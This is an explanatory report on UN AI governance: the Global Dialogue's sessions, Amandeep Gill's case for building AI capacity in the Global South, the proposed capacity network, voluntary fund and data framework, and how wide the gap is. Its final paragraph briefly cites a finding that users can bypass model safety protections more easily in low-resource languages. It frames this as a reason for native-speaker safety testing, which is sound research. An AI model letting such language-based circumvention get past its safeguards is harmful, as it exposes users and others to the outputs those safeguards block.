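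According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, more than 3,000 people came to the first session, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. Participants discussed the opportunities of AI, the gaps between countries, safety and interoperability, and human rights. They then spent a session called "Dialogue of Dialogues" on how the many existing initiatives could fit together. The US sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first.

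Gill said at the opening ceremony that inclusion was not a box to tick and that the Dialogue had to continue beyond one or two rounds. The next morning, he introduced the session on safety and interoperability with a speech on fragmentation. His office had supported ITU and UNESCO, which ran the secretariat, and he announced that his office would take over coordination for 2027.

The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September. One of its four areas of "emerging convergence" is that countries need to cooperate on "inclusive and interoperable approaches", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The agreement covers the goal, but countries still have to do the harder work of deciding which terms and tests to share.

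Scholars and policy analysts have mostly judged the Dialogue a useful start with modest prospects. Ayalew and his co-authors doubt that basic principles of governance will produce a common understanding, and think universal access to AI is the theme most likely to yield commitments. In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij argues that the presence of every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes agreement on substance harder. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) finds that the "Dialogue of Dialogues" approach cannot counter the technological dominance of the United States and China, but that other countries can use it to link their initiatives and strengthen their collective position. One speaker at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe compared the UN's most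 plausible role to an orchestra conductor's.

These judgements fit Gill's idea better than Guterres's baselines. A group of willing countries can agree on a test for X-ray software without waiting for the United States or China, but a minimum standard for the most powerful systems would have little effect without them. The Costa Rican co-chair wanted progress on her list of shared terms, documents and tests before the second session, which will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The General Assembly has not yet authorised a third session.

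## What a fair share for the Global South means

"There is a concentration of AI capacity in some areas," Gill told AI Governance Day by video in May 2024. ITU quotes him as calling for urgent action on this, partly because of harms a panel had just discussed and partly to steer "investments, political interest, and talent" towards AI for the SDGs. He added that the UN could help countries build capacity. At Davos that January, according to GZERO Media's *AI is an opportunity to build trust with the Global South* (2024), he called AI a test of whether the world could repair a growing lack of trust with the Global South, and warned of geopolitical consequences if it failed.

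A fair share could mean that poorer countries benefit from AI capacity that already exists elsewhere, or that they have more of their own. A laboratory in California, for example, can work on malaria without training any engineers in Malawi. Gill's 2024 remark fits either meaning, but by 2025 he was arguing mainly for building capacity in the poorer countries themselves.

### The July 2025 session

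On the afternoon of 10 July 2025, Gill spoke at a 45-minute session on AI solutions and the Global Digital Compact. The session took place in Geneva during the week of AI for Good, but it was part of the forum of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process on digital development that was marking its 20th year. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2025), he arrived late from ITU's lunch. Sasha Rubel of Amazon's cloud business recalled that he had talked at the lunch about how to get from data to "life-saving action" faster.

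Gill told the WSIS audience that the United States and China were so successful in deploying AI because both have a broad digital economy, so "those seeds are falling on fertile land". He said other countries should not run "a blind race" to match OpenAI or its Chinese rival DeepSeek chip for chip. They should first build digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity and payments, along with data rules, skills and cybersecurity. Online trade and government services would come early. He expected AI products to emerge "in an organic way" once enough data flowed through these systems.

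This takes years, and the leading countries will keep advancing in the meantime. Ciyong Zou, deputy head of the UN's industrial development agency, had just told the same audience that AI could help developing countries leapfrog whole stages of infrastructure. Gill hoped for some of that too. He thought generative AI might lower the barriers to adopting AI, "fingers crossed", while raising the barriers to developing it. But the obstacles his office had collected from smaller businesses support his more patient approach, because an easy-to-use chatbot removes few of them. The businesses' main worry was a shortage of qualified staff, followed by poor data, unreliable electricity and computing power, and the price of licences.

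### A seat, the means and the benefits

Diplomats use "inclusion" to mean a role in making the rules for AI, the means to build and adapt it (computing power, data and skills), or a share of its benefits, such as better health care or higher incomes. A country can have any of these without the others.

Senegal votes in the General Assembly, and one of its experts, Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, was a member of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. In 2024 that body found that no developing country hosted any of the world's top 100 computing clusters able to train large models. The finding is a rough indicator, because most of these clusters lack the best chips for AI, and it can only be right if China does not count as a developing country. Senegal's vote can help it press for money or for tests in Wolof, but it does not give a start-up in Dakar anywhere to train a large model. The company would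 probably have to rent computing power abroad, on the owner's terms.

Kiribati, a Pacific state of some 130,000 people, is closer to the opposite case. Karim reports that AI that monitors fishing has helped it recover about $2 million in fines, and quotes a description of such gains as "wins within a system the Pacific did not design". The sum is significant for so small a country, and Kiribati did not need a data centre to get it. But if the supplier raised the price or dropped the product, Kiribati's vote at the UN would give it no leverage over the supplier.

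Access can also bring no benefit. Bogdan-Martin told the 2025 summit about an app in West Africa meant to diagnose sick livestock from photographs. Its developers had trained it on foreign breeds. It kept getting the diagnosis wrong, and the farmers stopped using it.

The Scientific Panel reached a similar view in a November 2026 brief on capacity building. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the Panel found that AI made for specific tasks in health and agriculture had already brought documented benefits, and that countries need not develop frontier models. But access alone did not guarantee a benefit, and systems that work well in English perform much worse in many other languages. The Panel recommended no single route, but noted that test questions written with native speakers let a country check a system itself. A poorer country may benefit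 most from having people who can do such checks. Without them, its diplomats have little evidence to bring to Geneva, and its ministries may not notice that a product has failed.

### How wide the gap is

Bogdan-Martin said in opening the 2025 summit that 85% of respondents to a survey of ITU's membership had no AI policy or strategy, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *We are the AI Generation* (2025). Mishra (2025), in *UN summit confronts AI’s dawn of wonders and warnings*, reported this as 85% of countries, which is too high. In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Guterres used Stanford University data to put the share of UN members without a national AI strategy in 2024 at 59%, and at 84% among the least developed countries. ITU's figure therefore fits the poorest countries quite well but not the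 world as a whole. Having a strategy does not prove much, since many governments that have one have no clear plan for carrying it out.

Her other figure came from researchers who had mapped the world's AI data centres and found them in only 32 countries, while more than 150 had none. The figure shows only whether a country has any such data centres, so a country with one modest site counts the same as the United States.

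In February 2026 Gill said that all of Africa had fewer than 1,000 graphics processing units (GPUs) in 2025, while one mid-level Chinese university had 1,200 and Meta had 600,000. GPUs are the chips that train and run most AI models. GeekWire's *UN digital envoy warns AI influence is concentrated* (2026), which covers a speech he gave in May, applies the African figure only to GPUs available to researchers and developers for training models on local-language data. This narrower claim is more plausible because it excludes chips that companies keep for their own use.

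The gap in use is smaller. About 1.2 billion people took up AI within three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries, according to *The Next Great Divergence*, from the UN Development Programme. That is still less than those countries' share of the world's population. Two in three people use AI tools in some rich countries, but only around 5% do in many low-income ones.

Estimates of future benefits are more speculative. According to Digital Watch's *United Nations High-Level Leaders’ Dialogue* (2025), Johanna Hill of the World Trade Organization told another WSIS session on 10 July 2025 that wide adoption of AI could add 14 percentage points to the growth of world trade by 2040. Uneven adoption would halve that gain, and low-income countries would miss out on the rise in productivity. These are simulations, but they suggest that richer countries would also lose something if poorer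 ones fell behind.

### The network, the fund and the data framework

Three of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations dealt with the means to use AI.

The capacity network would link training and research centres around the world. A health researcher in a country with few chips could apply for computing time at a centre elsewhere, get help from its trainers and test a model in a sandbox before using it on patients. The network would also run online courses, offer fellowships at universities and technology companies, and teach officials how to govern AI.

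This proposal has advanced furthest. Saudi Arabia and Kenya first called for a network during a General Assembly session, and by 20 February 2026 fourteen countries had nominated institutions, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). The countries included Brazil, China, India, Ethiopia, Guinea and Slovakia. Members had agreed on a framework for cooperation, and each fills in an "offer sheet" listing the services it can provide. Six centres had met in Dakar, and another meeting was due in Riyadh before July. They were also preparing blueprints for countries that have no centre to nominate, which are likely to be those in greatest need.

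Most of what members described in February was teaching. A Saudi centre had put 6,000 women from 86 countries through a 26-hour online course in a year, and Kenya had used the programme to train over 300 women in its foreign ministry. The centre reported a completion rate of 89%, which cannot be a share of all 29,000 people who registered. Sharing computing time will be a harder test of the network, because each outside use adds to the owner's costs, whereas courses cost little to share.

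A global fund would pay for what countries could not otherwise get, including shared computing power, data sets, testing tools and a library of models. The Advisory Body wanted to put "a floor under the AI divide" and said it did not intend to guarantee anyone access to the most advanced chips. In the Compact, governments asked Guterres only for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity building.

Guterres replied in July 2025 with a five-tier scale. Countries in tier 0 have weak infrastructure and hardly any AI expertise, those in tier 1 run early trials in fields like health and farming, and those in tier 4 develop leading models. He proposed starting with $1–3 billion, which would move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years and some others to tier 2. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes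 a fund steered by donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients, with independent technical panels assessing projects. Money could come from governments, charities, development banks and digital asset exchanges. Large technology platforms could also donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower rate.

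Guterres repeated the call in New Delhi in February 2026, saying the target was $3 billion, less than 1% of one technology company's yearly revenue, according to the United Nations. No launch or pledge seems to have followed. United Nations' *News and Resources* lists the work of Gill's office up to July 2026, and its heading still has Guterres calling for the fund. United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, an official tracker of the Compact, marks the task "Completed" because he submitted his proposals. The African Development Bank and UNDP launched their own plan, the "AI 10 Billion Initiative", in Nairobi in February 2026, and in October they were still working to move it "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026).

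Much of the world produces little data that AI developers can use, and people whose data ends up in a model seldom have a say in it. The data framework is meant to address both problems. The Advisory Body wanted a UN agency, perhaps the one that drafts model laws for international trade, to start work on shared definitions and on standards for recording where training data comes from. It also suggested model contracts, marketplaces for anonymised data, and data trusts, in which a trustee acts for the people concerned in deciding who may use their data. A farmers' cooperative could then license its crop records to a developer and keep some control over them. The framework would create no new legal rights. It has had much less publicity than the network and the fund, and press reports of Gill's main speech on the subject in 2026 mention only those two.

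### New Delhi, February 2026

Gill gave that speech as a public lecture at the India International Centre on 16 February 2026, the day India's AI Impact Summit began. Shyam Saran, a former Indian foreign secretary, chaired it. Gill said that the countries that gained most from earlier technologies were those that spread them widely through their economies. As an example, he said England took the steam engine from France and used it to dominate mass production. This history is doubtful, since British engineers did most to develop the steam engine, but his general point about adoption doesn't depend on it.

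According to ThePrint's *AI both ‘idiot’ and ‘savant’, can replace human experts with virtual workers* (2026), Gill presented the $3 billion fund as a way to help 80 to 90 countries adapt open-source models to local needs rather than build frontier models. This put a price on his "fertile land" argument of 2025. His position had also shifted somewhat since 2024, when he wanted to direct investment and talent towards the SDGs. He was now asking for a minimum of computing power, data, skills and policy inside each country.

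It is less certain that Gill used the best-known phrase from his visit, a warning of a "second great divergence" between North and South. The phrase echoes historians' name for the period when industrial Europe pulled far ahead of Asia. Boston Global Forum's *Amandeep Singh Gill at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) attributes it to him, in a summary that seems to combine several appearances. The reports of the lecture in ThePrint and The Tribune's *AI more disruptive than steam engine, electricity* include his warning about an "AI divide" but not this phrase. UNDP was using almost the same phrase for its own report.

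### Votes, donations and severe risks

More seats at the UN do not give developing countries more computing power. Gill told Devex that February that the Scientific Panel and the Indian summit could help shift power and opportunity towards the Global South. That seems optimistic, because companies and investors decide where to build data centres, and they care more about cheap electricity than UN votes. Seats do help developing countries influence rules. In September 2026 Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries could not remain "mere users" of other people's technology or receive standards they had little part in writing, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Governments are also large customers, so if several refused to buy systems that had not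 been tested in their languages, suppliers would have a reason to test them.

Sceptics can also point out that voluntary funds tend to stay small. Even if donors gave the full $3 billion, 80 to 90 countries would get about $35 million each, spread over several years. That could pay for teachers, data collection and rented computing time, but not for a large data centre. Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist on the Advisory Body, argued in *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech* that without a fund the world risked repeating its failure on climate change, when rich countries acted but left the Global South unable to do so. That failure also shows how hard it is to get rich countries to pay.

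Private donors can give sums like this without the UN. The day before Gill's WSIS session, Microsoft announced more than $4 billion in donations and in AI and cloud technology over five years for schools, colleges and charities worldwide. That is more than the UN's target, but Microsoft chooses the recipients, and they learn to work with Microsoft's products. The best argument for a UN fund is that the countries receiving the money would help decide how to spend it.

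A different worry is that development will crowd out attention to severe risks. Time at a summit is limited, and training officials in Dakar will not make the most powerful American or Chinese models easier to control. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, observed that the series of summits that began in Britain had drifted away from its focus on safety. ISAS's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), from a research institute in Singapore, describes the same change more favourably, as a broadening to include development and inclusion.

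But Gill did not treat the two as competing. In New Delhi he also spoke about models whose behaviour nobody can explain and about the unknowns of superintelligence. Wagner addressed the Security Council in the same session as the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who urged governments to cooperate on managing AI. Some of the work also overlaps. The Scientific Panel found that users can get around a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data, so native speakers who test models in those languages are also doing safety research.
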